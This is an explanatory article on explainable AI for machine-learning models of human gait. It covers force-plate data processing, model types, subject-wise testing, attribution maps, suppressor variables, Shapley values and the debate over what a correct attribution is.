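# Interpreting machine-learning models of human movement

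## Movement data, the models trained on them, and what an explanation is

Biomechanics is the study of how bodies move and the forces involved. Its main clinical use is gait analysis, which records how a person walks or runs so that clinicians can describe an impairment and follow its treatment. A single session produces dozens of interrelated curves from different parts of the body, which even experienced clinicians find hard to read. Researchers have therefore turned to machine learning. They give a program many recordings together with the right answers, such as diagnoses, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches those answers. The resulting model can then label people who were not in those recordings. It outputs a class or a number without showing which part of the movement led to that result. Methods that try to provide this explanation are called explainable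 AI, or XAI.

### From the walkway to a row of numbers

*Machine Learning in Biomechanics* (Dindorf, Horst and colleagues, 2025) surveys the four kinds of instrument that produce most of the data. Infrared cameras track reflective markers on the skin, and software turns the marker positions into joint angles. Joint angles are kinematic data, which describe movement without the forces that cause it. Force plates in the floor measure the ground reaction force, the force the ground exerts on the foot, in vertical, fore-aft and sideways components. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes. Outside the laboratory, people can wear inertial sensors (IMUs), small devices that measure acceleration and rotation. Some quantities can't be measured directly and have to be calculated, such as the joint moment, which is the turning effect of forces about a joint.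 The calculation, called inverse dynamics, combines the ground reaction force with the motion of the limb segments.

*GaitRec, a large-scale ground reaction force dataset of healthy and impaired gait* (Horsak, Slijepcevic and colleagues, 2020) presents 75,732 walking trials from 2,084 patients of an Austrian rehabilitation centre and 211 healthy controls. Each person walked along a walkway of about 10 metres with two force plates level with the floor, one for each foot. An assessor kept a trial if the walking looked natural and each foot landed cleanly on its plate. The plates took 2,000 readings a second, and the centre's archive kept 250 of them. At 120 steps a minute, the foot stays on the ground for about 0.6 seconds, so each force curve began as roughly 150 values.

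Horsak and colleagues isolated the step by discarding everything below 25 newtons. They then smoothed the curves using a low-pass filter with a cut-off of 20 cycles per second (Hz), which keeps slow changes and damps fast ones. They stretched or compressed each curve to 101 points, one for every percent of the step from 0 to 100, because steps differ in duration. Finally, they divided the forces by body weight, which makes people of different weights easier to compare.

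These settings are choices, and they vary between studies. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of person recognition, used a threshold of 10 newtons and filtered forces at 50 Hz and marker positions at 12 Hz. Processing can also introduce artifacts. Horsak and colleagues warn that their processed curves vary slightly at the first and last point, which might affect a model. Shared settings make data sets compatible, so the *Gutenberg Gait Database*, a collection from healthy walkers, follows the GaitRec procedure to let others pool the two.

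The last step joins the curves end to end. In *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2020) used a GaitRec subset of 132 patients and 62 controls. Three force components for each foot give six curves of 101 points, or 606 numbers. Positions 1 to 303 hold the affected leg (sideways, fore-aft, then vertical force) and positions 304 to 606 the other leg. The moment at 20% of stance on the affected side therefore appears three times, at positions 21, 122 and 223. The controls have no affected leg, so the researchers assigned the order of their legs at random. In some experiments they also rescaled each of the six signals to run from −1 to 1, because the vertical force is much larger than the other two and could otherwise dominate.

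### The stance phase and its force curve

A gait cycle runs from one contact of a foot with the ground to that foot's next contact. The stance phase, when the foot is on the ground, takes up about the first 60%, and the swing phase takes up the rest. *Step‐by‐step insight into gait analysis* (Spallone, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual subdivisions. Joint angles are usually plotted against the whole cycle and force curves often against stance alone, so the table has both scales.

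| Phase | % of gait cycle | % of stance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heel strike | 0–2 | 0–3 | The foot meets the ground |
| Loading response | 2–12 | 3–20 | The leg takes over the body's weight; the other foot is about to leave the ground |
| Mid stance | 12–30 | 20–50 | The body passes over the foot |
| Terminal stance | 30–50 | 50–83 | The heel rises and the calf muscles push |
| Pre-swing | 50–60 | 83–100 | The other foot has landed; the toes leave the ground |

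The vertical force over this period is shaped like the letter M. It climbs steeply from zero and passes body weight as the leg brakes the body's downward motion. It then falls below body weight in mid stance, rises above it again when the calf muscles push off, and returns to zero as the other leg takes the load. The vertical force under both feet together equals *m*(*g* + *a*), where *m* is body mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *a* the upward acceleration of the body's centre of mass. *A Wireless Flexible Sensorized Insole for Gait Analysis* puts the first peak between 15% and 25% of stance and the second between 70% and 80%. In the two people tested there, faster walking raised the first peak and deepened the dip between the peaks. Slow walkers have a flatter M, whether or not they have knee problems.

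### What the models do

The most common task is classification, such as distinguishing healthy from impaired movement, or hip, knee and ankle disorders from one another. Person recognition is classification with one class per individual. Dindorf and colleagues cite studies that identified 671 people with 99.3% accuracy from forces, and 79 people with 98.9% accuracy from muscle activity. In estimation tasks the output is a quantity, such as a knee moment computed from inertial sensors when no force plate is available. Predicting injury risk requires recordings from before the injury, which are scarcer. *Explainable Machine-Learning based Detection of Knee Injuries in Runners* (Fuentes-Jiménez, García-de-Villa and colleagues, 2026), for example, used data from runners who already had one of two painful knee conditions, patellofemoral pain syndrome or iliotibial band syndrome, so its models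 detect injuries rather than forecast them.

Linear models are the simplest. Each input *x*ᵢ gets a weight *w*ᵢ, and the score is *f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. A score above zero might mean "patient". Logistic regression turns this score into a probability. A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the weights that leave the widest gap between the classes, and other SVMs use curved boundaries. *Scoping Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Marker-Based Clinical Gait Analysis* (Dibbern, Krzak and colleagues, 2025) covers 105 studies published up to July 2023. Some kind of SVM gave the best result in 29 of them, which had an average of 116 participants.

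Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, each a chain of if–then tests such as "if peak knee flexion is below 50°, go left". Anyone can read a small tree, but single trees tend to fit the quirks of their training data. A random forest trains hundreds of trees on random portions of the data and inputs and takes their majority vote. Boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted mainly to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. In the runners with patellofemoral pain, a single tree working from whole curves reached 55.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A forest of 200 trees reached 65.3%, but that is too many trees for a person to follow by eye.

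Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Slijepcevic and colleagues trained one with two hidden layers of 768 units each, giving it more than a million adjustable numbers, on a data set of 970 trials. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide short filters along the signal to detect local shapes wherever they occur. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process the signal one point at a time and keep a memory of earlier points.

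The extra complexity does not always improve performance. On the GaitRec subset, the CNN did no better than the linear SVM on any of six tasks, and on one it was about three percentage points worse. For the runners with patellofemoral pain, however, Fuentes-Jiménez and colleagues got 77.9% with a CNN and 71.7% with a linear SVM. Dibbern and colleagues conclude from the literature that traditional models perform well on small data sets and that deep networks do better on large ones. The studies in which neural networks performed best averaged 815 participants.

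### Testing on people the model has not met

All these percentages depend on how the researchers divided their data. Each person contributes several trials that closely resemble each other. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a model can identify the walker and output that person's diagnosis without having learned anything about the disease. The person-recognition results show how easily this could happen. A subject-wise split prevents it by keeping all of a person's trials in the same set. Slijepcevic and colleagues divided their participants into ten parts, trained on eight, used one to monitor the training and tested on the last, then rotated the parts until each had served as the test set.

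Recent wearable-sensor studies, including *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals* and *Subject-Level Classification of Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head*, warn that splitting data into training and test sets by gait cycle inflates results. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, a large study with negative results, showed this directly with heart recordings. Performance looked significantly better when records from the same person fell on both sides of the split. Dindorf and colleagues still found several gait studies that had split trials at random. The flaw also affects any explanation of such a model, because the features the model uses may reflect personal habits.

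Accuracy can also mislead when one class is much larger than the other. In GaitRec, 91% of the people are patients, so a model that classified everyone as a patient would be 91% accurate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. The curve plots the share of patients correctly flagged against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off on the model's score. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level, which is what the model that classifies everyone as a patient gets.

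### From peak values to whole curves

For decades researchers reduced each curve to a few preselected measures, such as peak knee flexion, and compared the groups on those. *Alteration of movement patterns in low back pain* names two biases this causes. "Regional focus bias" occurs when researchers miss a difference elsewhere in the movement. "Inter-component covariation bias" occurs when they test the three directions of a joint's motion separately although the directions vary together. Whole-curve methods such as statistical parametric mapping (SPM), which finds where along a curve two groups differ significantly, don't require researchers to choose a point in advance.

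Testing a curve at 101 points gives many more chances of a false alarm than testing it at one, so the threshold for significance must be higher. *Region-of-interest analyses of one-dimensional biomechanical trajectories* (Pataky, Robinson and Vanrenterghem, 2016) compared the two approaches using the knee angles of eight people performing two sidestepping manoeuvres. Peak flexion differed significantly when tested alone. The whole-curve test found no significant difference at the peak, but it found differences in other parts of the movement that the peak value could not have shown. Stretching curves to 101 points also aligns only their two ends, so two walkers can be in different phases of the step at the same percentage.

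Whether whole curves improve prediction over single values depends on the model. When Fuentes-Jiménez and colleagues replaced single values with whole stance curves, the linear SVM's accuracy in classifying patellofemoral pain rose from 67.4% to 71.5%, while that of a Gaussian process, a probabilistic classifier, fell from 69.5% to 61.1%. Accuracy varied by several points between test sets, so both changes are uncertain. Their CNN reached 76.2% on curves alone, but they did not train it on single values alone, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the curves and how much from the network.

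Using whole curves as inputs also creates much of the need for explanation, because a model with 606 inputs, unlike one with five, has no short list of named variables to report on.

### What an explanation consists of

Most explanations in this field are attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. For a linear model, they are simple to calculate given a reference input *r*, a set of values that stand for "absent", such as the group mean. An input with weight *w*ᵢ and value *x*ᵢ contributes *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ), and the contributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), where *f* is the model's output. Suppose the weight at the second force peak is −4, the mean there is 1.10 body weights and a patient reaches 1.00. The contribution is −4 × (1.00 − 1.10) = +0.4 towards "patient". Non-linear models have no single weight per input, and attribution methods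 differ in how they divide up the output without one.

A saliency map shows attributions over the signal. Slijepcevic and colleagues coloured the force curves with warm colours where a value supported the class, cool colours where it counted against it, and black where it hardly mattered. Some researchers, including Fuentes-Jiménez and colleagues, use the term only for a method that measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input. Attributions can also cover units larger than single points. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) used skeleton data from people with Parkinson's disease and assigned scores to 17 joints, to 4 time windows, or to the 68 combinations of the two.

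Whatever the unit, giving each input one score leaves out the relations between inputs. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that models of time series use relations between moments, which a list of separate scores cannot express. For example, a gait model might respond to the drop in force from the first peak to the valley. The map would colour both places without showing that the model responded to the drop.

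A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the prediction for one trial of one patient, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or data set. Many gait studies produce global explanations by averaging local ones, as Slijepcevic and colleagues did over all trials of a class. Averaging can mislead because opposite scores cancel. If a high value in one region of the signal counts towards the diagnosis in half the patients and against it in the other half, the region looks irrelevant.

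Any of these explanations can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it describes what the model computes, and its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what experts expect. If a model exploited the small irregularities at the ends of the processed GaitRec curves, a faithful map would colour those ends. A clinician would rightly call the map absurd as an account of a knee injury, but it would be useful because it would show that the model relies on those irregularities. A method that coloured the two force peaks for every model would look sensible but reveal nothing about the models. Plausibility is easier to check because experts can look at the map, whereas real recordings, as Papillon and colleagues point out, come with no true attributions against which to check faithfulness.

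### Three questions that one map can seem to answer

Suppose a model separates people with knee osteoarthritis from healthy walkers, and a map highlights the vertical force in mid stance and at its peaks. Readers may take the map as an answer to any of three questions.

When the question is what the model computes, the map is a claim about one trained model, that changing the values the map marks will change the model's score. This claim has to be tested with experiments on the model rather than with knowledge of knees.

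How the groups differ is a question about people, and answering it needs no model. Spallone and colleagues report that patients with knee osteoarthritis have lower force peaks and a flatter M-shaped force curve, and SPM can test such a difference directly. These differences may not match what a model uses, because a model can ignore a real difference when another input already separates the groups just as well.

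Neither the map nor the group comparison shows what causes the difference, or whether a treatment such as training the patient to push off harder would help the knee. A flat M may come from pain, weak muscles or simply slow walking, and the patients in the study by Slijepcevic and colleagues walked 10 to 17% more slowly than the controls. Finding the cause or a treatment takes an intervention, or at least measurements over time. Slijepcevic and colleagues expressly make no causal claim for their explanations. Fuentes-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that their heatmaps may support strategies for preventing injury, but their data can't support this, because the runners were already injured when they were recorded and the pain may have changed the way they ran.

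## Why non-linear models of movement are hard to interpret

A non-linear model has no fixed weight for each input, because how much an input matters depends on the values of the other inputs. For example, a decision tree may test knee flexion only in people whose steps are short, and a unit in a neural network may respond to one patient's push-off but output zero for the next patient's. Measurements of a moving body also overlap and depend on one another, which makes even a linear model's weights hard to interpret and adds to the difficulty of interpreting non-linear models.

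### Overlapping inputs

Neighbouring points on a movement curve carry nearly the same information. When Horsak and colleagues prepared the GaitRec force curves, they filtered out most changes faster than 20 cycles per second. About 40 values per second are enough to describe a signal without faster changes, so a 0.6-second stance phase holds roughly 24 independent values, spread over 101 points in the processed curve.

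The way the body moves also makes measurements overlap. While both feet are on the ground, they share the body's weight, so a rise in force under one foot usually comes with a fall under the other. In the swing phase, the hip, knee and ankle bend together so the foot clears the ground.

Researchers often remove the most obvious duplicate inputs before training a model. Aghababa and Andrysek (2024), in *Exploration and demonstration of explainable machine learning models*, trained models to tell which of two prosthetic knees a person was wearing. They took 19 measures from videos of 21 people with above-knee amputations and dropped three that were highly correlated with others (R² above 0.9): the range of motion of each knee and one of two measures of walking velocity. Features related to knee flexion then ranked as the most influential. Range of motion could not appear in that ranking because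 it had been removed, and when a near-duplicate is removed, its importance is attributed to the input that remains. Comparing inputs two at a time can also miss relations among three, and some of these remained in the data. The two step lengths add up to roughly the stride length, and the researchers calculated symmetry indices from left and right values that were also inputs.

Overlap matters for interpretation because it lets different models produce the same output. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the forces at 20% and 21% of stance, and that they are equal in every recording. Then these four models give identical predictions for everyone:

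- *x*₁
- *x*₂
- (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2
- 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂

Models that are equally accurate on test data can divide the weight between two correlated points differently. They may put all of it on one point, all on the other, half on each, or a large positive weight on one and a large negative weight on the other. The training procedure determines which of these models a researcher gets. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from linear modelling. The lasso, which penalises weights so that few inputs remain, tends to pick single inputs from a correlated group, while the elastic net, which uses a slightly different penalty, spreads the weight over the group.

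Models that give similar outputs on clean recordings can give different outputs on noisy ones. If each of the two forces has independent noise of size σ, the output of 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ has noise of about 3.6σ, while the output of the averaging model has about 0.7σ. A similar effect may explain a result in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*. Two linear models were trained to recognise 57 people from their ground reaction forces. A one-layer network reached 95.4% accuracy and a support vector machine reached 100%. The researchers then added random noise to one input value after another. On their measure of lost accuracy, the network scored 45.6 and the support vector machine 18.6. Although both models were linear and similarly accurate, they had evidently learned quite different weights.

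However, the same study found that its relevance maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), were mostly similar across network architectures. Overlap makes conflicting explanations possible, but models trained in similar ways on the same data may still learn similar solutions.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that methods giving one score to each input and time point cannot satisfy two reasonable demands at once. The first is that equivalent models, meaning those that agree on all realistic data, should receive the same attributions. The second is that an input that adds nothing once the others are known should receive zero. The second demand is awkward for the duplicated force values. Each value adds nothing once the other is known, so both would get zero, and the map would be blank although the model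 depends entirely on that part of the curve.

### Inputs that help only by cancelling noise

A model can also rely on an input that carries no information about the diagnosis. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a two-input case that goes back to work by Stefan Haufe and others in 2014. The inputs follow

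**x** = **a***z* + **η**, with **a** = (1, 0).

Here *z* is the class, +1 for healthy and −1 for patient, and the two classes are equally common. The noise **η** has two normally distributed parts with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*. The inputs are *x*₁ = *z* + η₁ and *x*₂ = η₂, so the second input contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first.

Take a score of the form *x*₁ + *kx*₂, which equals *z* + (η₁ + *k*η₂). Changing *k* leaves the signal *z* as it is, so the best *k* is the one that makes the noise smallest. The variance of the noise is

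*s*₁² + 2*kcs*₁*s*₂ + *k*²*s*₂².

Setting the derivative of the noise variance with respect to *k* to zero gives *k* = −*cs*₁/*s*₂, the optimal ratio of the second weight to the first. This ratio is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. The remaining noise has variance *s*₁²(1 − *c*²). No non-linear rule does better on data of this kind, so a well-trained neural network would approximate this linear one.

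With *s*₁² = 0.8, *s*₂² = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. The second input's weight is therefore about as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second input alone classifies only 50% of cases correctly, which is chance. The first input alone classifies about 87% correctly, and the two together about 97%.

A hypothetical gait study shows how this could mislead. Let *x*₁ be the peak vertical force and *x*₂ the walking speed, both measured from the average. The disease lowers the peak, and faster walking raises it. The researchers have matched the groups for speed, so speed alone does not predict who is ill. (If the groups differed in speed, speed would be a confounder, which would require other checks.) Two people have the same peak force of 0.3. One walks at average speed and scores 0.3, so the model labels that person healthy. The other walks 0.8 units faster than average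 and scores 0.3 − 0.81 = −0.51, so the model labels that person a patient. The different labels are justified, because a healthy fast walker should have produced a higher peak. But an attribution map for the second person shows fast walking as strong evidence of disease. A clinician could conclude, without support from the data, that patients walk faster than healthy people or that they ought to slow down.

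This can happen even without a separate speed measurement, because any part of the force curve that varies with speed but not with the disease could have the same effect.

Looking only at the highest-ranked inputs does not solve the problem. If the noise in the first input is three times as large as in the second and the correlation is still 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input. Weights depend on units, so a fairer comparison multiplies each weight by the spread of its input, which gives the typical size of its contribution. By that measure, the suppressor can never rank above the informative input in this two-input case. In the example, it still contributes about half as much, which could rank it above weaker signs of the disease in a model with many inputs.

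Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list the popular methods that credit suppressors. The table adds two that do not.

| Method | What it does | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the score reacts to a small change in each input | Yes |
| LRP and deep Taylor decomposition | Pass the score back through the network's layers | Yes |
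| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a reference input | Yes |
| Shapley values and SHAP | Average an input's contribution over all orders of adding inputs | Yes, in the usual versions |
| LIME | Fits a simple model around one prediction | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles one input between people and measures the loss of accuracy | Yes |
| Pixel flipping | Removes inputs and measures the loss of accuracy | Yes |
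| Partial dependence plot | Averages the output while one input varies | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Finds a small change that alters the prediction | Yes |
| Activation pattern | Measures how each input varies together with the score | No |
| FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) | Measures how the average score differs between values of an input | No |

Several of these methods are common in gait research. A systematic review, *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*, found 12 studies that used techniques, including LRP, that were designed for one type of model.

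The result also holds with more than two inputs. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 data sets of small images with 64 pixels each. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. By their definition, a correct map would leave the right half dark. With the strongest signal, the activation pattern and FIRM separated informative from uninformative pixels almost perfectly, while LIME and permutation importance stayed at an AUROC of about 0.6, not far above chance. Permutation importance and LRP even assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left, which held only the signal.

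These data are constructed, and the researchers write that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. Real suppressors are also unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the target. Still, the conditions that produce suppressors are all present in gait recordings, where walking speed, body size and measurement error affect many inputs at once.

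### The activation pattern and its limits

The activation pattern avoids the problem by asking how each input varies together with the model's score. For a linear model with weights **w**, it is

**p** = Cov(**x**, **x**)**w**,

where Cov(**x**, **x**) is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. Each entry of **p** is the covariance between one input and the score. In the two-input case with weights 1 and −1.01, the entry for the second input is the covariance of the two inputs minus 1.01 times the variance of the second, or 0.506 − 1.012 × 0.5 = 0. The entry for the first input is 1.29. In the gait example this means that fast walkers get the same scores as slow walkers on average, although the speed value goes into every score.

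The calculation needs the training data as well as the model, because the weights alone do not show what role an input plays. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights that cancel noise in one data set would combine independent evidence in another where the inputs are unrelated.

The idea is harder to extend to non-linear models. PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate a pattern for each unit of a neural network and pass it back through the layers. They did well on the 64-pixel images, but their maps for a single image closely matched their maps for the whole data set and barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach to explanations of single predictions by non-linear models, using a method called PatternLocal. According to Haufe and colleagues, PatternLocal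 and PatternGAM, a related method for additive models, did better than earlier methods on non-linear test data and exclude suppressors under defined conditions.

Another possible remedy is whitening, which removes the correlations between inputs before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether this reduces the credit that suppressors get. In the two-input example, it helps only partly. Symmetric whitening, which changes the inputs as little as possible, lowers the size of the weight ratio from 1.01 to about 0.39. It also mixes some of the first input into the second, so the second no longer represents walking speed alone.

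The activation pattern also has a limitation, because it looks at one input at a time and can miss information that inputs hold only in combination. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses a standard example from logic, the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In a gait version, each leg is equally likely to carry a high or a low load, independently of the other, and a clinician records asymmetry when the loads differ. Knowing the load on only one leg leaves the chance of asymmetry at 50%, while knowing both loads is enough to determine whether there is asymmetry. A model that solves this task perfectly has an activation pattern of zero for both legs. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that measures of single inputs are not enough in general, although Haufe is one of the main proponents of the activation pattern.

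### Products have no unique division

Many quantities in mechanics are products of other quantities. A joint moment, for example, is roughly a force multiplied by a lever arm. At the ankle, the lever arm is the distance from the joint to the line along which the ground pushes on the foot, and it grows as the pressure moves from the heel towards the toes. If a model estimates the ankle moment by multiplying the two, a force of 800 N and a lever arm of 0.12 m in late stance give an output of 96 Nm.

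Working out how much each input contributes to the ankle moment of 96 Nm requires a reference input. We can use an earlier time point, when the force was 700 N, the lever arm 0.05 m and the ankle moment 35 Nm. The difference is 61 Nm, and each input's share of it depends on which input is changed first. Changing the force first adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 Nm, and then changing the lever arm adds 800 × 0.07 = 56 Nm. In the opposite order, the lever arm adds 700 × 0.07 = 49 Nm and the force adds 100 × 0.12 = 12 Nm. The Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all orders, which is 8.5 Nm for the force and 52.5 Nm for the lever arm.

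The two orders disagree because 7 of the 61 Nm exist only when both inputs change. Shapley values split this joint part equally, which is a convention and not a fact about ankles. The result also depends heavily on the reference:

| Reference input | Ankle moment at the reference | Force's share | Lever arm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 N, 0.05 m | 35 Nm | 8.5 Nm | 52.5 Nm |
| 800 N, 0.05 m | 40 Nm | 0 Nm | 56 Nm |
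| 0 N, 0 m | 0 Nm | 48 Nm | 48 Nm |

With a reference of zero, neither input produces anything without the other, so they share the 96 Nm equally. All three rows are correct, but each compares late stance with a different reference, which in the last row is a foot that is off the ground. The claim that "the lever arm contributed most" is therefore incomplete unless the reference is given.

The shares also don't show that the model multiplies force by lever arm. A model that added 0.085 Nm for every extra newton and 7.5 Nm for every extra centimetre of lever arm would have the same shares as the first row. *InstaSHAP* (2025) names interaction and correlation between inputs as the two things a Shapley value alone cannot capture. The difference between adding and multiplying matters if someone uses the explanation to predict what would happen next. In the product model, an extra newton adds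 0.12 Nm in late stance but only 0.05 Nm at the earlier time point, because its effect depends on where the pressure is.

A network that estimates joint moments from inertial sensors has to approximate such products without measuring either factor, and the information about both may be spread over several sensors.

### People who move differently

A formula for the ankle moment applies to everyone, but people with the same diagnosis can move differently. Of two people with the same painful knee, one might protect it by landing more softly and the other by pushing off less. In a hypothetical group, half of the patients land softly and have an attribution of 0.6 at the first force peak and 0 at the second. The other half push off weakly and have the reverse. The group average is 0.3 at both peaks, which suggests two mild abnormalities, although no patient in the group has that pattern.

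Differences in timing blur the average further. If one person's force peaks at 15% of stance and another's at 25%, their average curve has a lower and broader hump than either person's own.

The person-recognition study shows how much the features useful for recognising someone can vary, even among healthy people. The network recognised one participant mainly from the sideways force at about 10% of the stride, and another mainly from the vertical force at about 90%. For two others, the most relevant feature was the vertical force at about 10% of stance, but the size or shape of that force differed between them. Of the six people whose joint-angle maps the paper shows, the network recognised only one mainly from the swing phase.

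Recognition may exaggerate the variety, since it depends on what is unusual about each person, whereas diagnosis depends on what patients have in common. But a non-linear classifier can still learn several ways to reach the same diagnosis. For example, it might output "patient" when either the landing is soft or the push-off is weak. If someone has both signs, correcting only one of them doesn't change the output. An attribution method that changes one input at a time therefore gives neither sign any credit, although together they fully account for the prediction.

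Explanations for individual people avoid this averaging. Aghababa and Andrysek compared these explanations with the ranking for the whole group to see whether a particular person followed it. Researchers can make this comparison only if they keep the individual maps as well as the mean.

### No recording comes with its explanation

Because real recordings come without true attributions, evaluations on them fall back on substitutes, and Haufe and colleagues argue that these can mislead.

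One substitute is to remove the inputs that the explanation marks as important and see whether the model gets worse. Removing a suppressor also makes the model worse. In the two-input example, removing the second input lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling it between people lowers accuracy to about 81%, because the model then subtracts another person's correction. The test shows that the model relies on the input, but not whether the input carries information about the disease.

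Expert judgement is another substitute. A clinician may reject a correct explanation because it shows a pattern that nobody knew about, or because it highlights a suppressor they know is unrelated to the disease. Someone who repeatedly sees a suppressor highlighted may also come to believe that it is a sign of the disease.

Artificial data can be used to check these maps, because the person who makes the data knows where the signal is. A gait researcher could take force curves from healthy walkers, lower the second peak in half of them, train a model to detect the change and see whether the maps mark the right place. Wilming, Budding and colleagues recommend that each field make such simulations routine. Passing the test would not prove that a method works on real patients, whose abnormalities are less tidy, but failing it would be evidence against the method.

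Even then, someone has to decide what counts as the right answer. In the 64-pixel images, the correct pixels were those with a statistical relation to the class, so any credit for a suppressor was an error. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), which creates images, time series and tables, defines importance by intervention, meaning how the model's output changes when someone changes part of the input. By that definition, a suppressor that the model uses should get credit, so a map that credits it could fail the first test but pass the second.

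### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

The two definitions are part of an unresolved dispute about what makes an attribution correct. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should highlight an input only if that input is statistically associated with the target. They call this a necessary condition for the main intended uses of attributions, which are checking models and data, making scientific discoveries and finding targets for treatment. Because the popular methods violate this condition, they conclude that none of these methods can reliably serve those purposes. For example, the map cannot be used to tell whether a highlighted part of the gait cycle is a sign of the disease or only helps to correct for speed.

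Attributing importance to a suppressor can be defended on the grounds that an attribution describes the model, and the model does use the suppressor. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this argument in causal terms, by separating a person's true properties from the values entered into the program. The entered values cause the program's output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, and attribution measures their effect on that output. The weight of −1.01 on speed therefore has practical consequences. If a faulty timer reports a speed 0.8 units too high, the model classifies a healthy walker with a score of 0.3 as a patient. A clinic that uses the model needs to know this, and the activation pattern, which is zero for speed, would not reveal it.

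Much of the disagreement is about what it means to change an input. A timer error changes the speed value but not the recorded force. When a person really walks faster, the peak force rises too, and in the example the two changes cancel on average. Haufe and colleagues use a noise-free version of the example, where the changes cancel exactly, to question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" such an input.

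Raskutti and colleagues offer a way to sort this out. They distinguish several meanings of relevance and treat them as different questions, not as competing estimates of one quantity. Applied to walking speed in the example, their distinctions give these answers:

| Kind of relevance | Question about walking speed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the score change if only the speed value changes? | Yes |
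| Statistical | Do patients and healthy walkers differ in speed? | No |
| Predictive | Does knowing the speed improve the diagnosis? | Yes, from about 87% to 97% |
| Causal | Would a change of speed cause or cure the disease? | No |

Of the three questions a map can seem to answer, Janzing and colleagues address what the model computes. Haufe and colleagues address how the groups differ, and also causes, because they regard an association as the first thing to establish when looking for a confounder or a treatment. Each side is right about its own question, but a study goes wrong when it computes an answer to one question and reports it as an answer to another. *Explainable AI for gait speed analysis from multimodal data fusion*, for example, describes LRP heatmaps as highlighting the regions with the most influence on the prediction, "such as areas exhibiting the most variation between classes".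 Influential regions can also be the ones that differ between classes, but the suppressor example shows that they need not be.

The condition that Haufe and colleagues propose is also too strict for some non-linear problems. In the example of the two legs, neither load alone is associated with asymmetry, so a method that met the condition could not mark either load as important. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that information can lie entirely in the relations between inputs, and they leave a definition for such cases to future work.

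Chen and colleagues take the middle position that the right attribution depends on its purpose. They compare two ways that Shapley methods fill in an input treated as absent. One draws replacement values from the whole data set, and the other draws them only from cases that resemble the person on the remaining inputs. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values. This lowered the predicted risk far more when the ranking was based on the whole data set, so that ranking better identified the inputs the model relied on. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The ranking based on similar cases found more of the 40, because it also credited genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with genes it did use.

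Drawing values from the whole data set creates inputs that never occur, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes. In a force curve, it can place one person's value at 40% of stance between another person's values at 39% and 41%, producing a spike that no real step would produce. Drawing from similar cases can credit an input that the model does not use. If a model uses only the force at 20% of stance, and the force at 21% always equals it, the force at 21% gets half the credit. The suppressor receives credit under both options.

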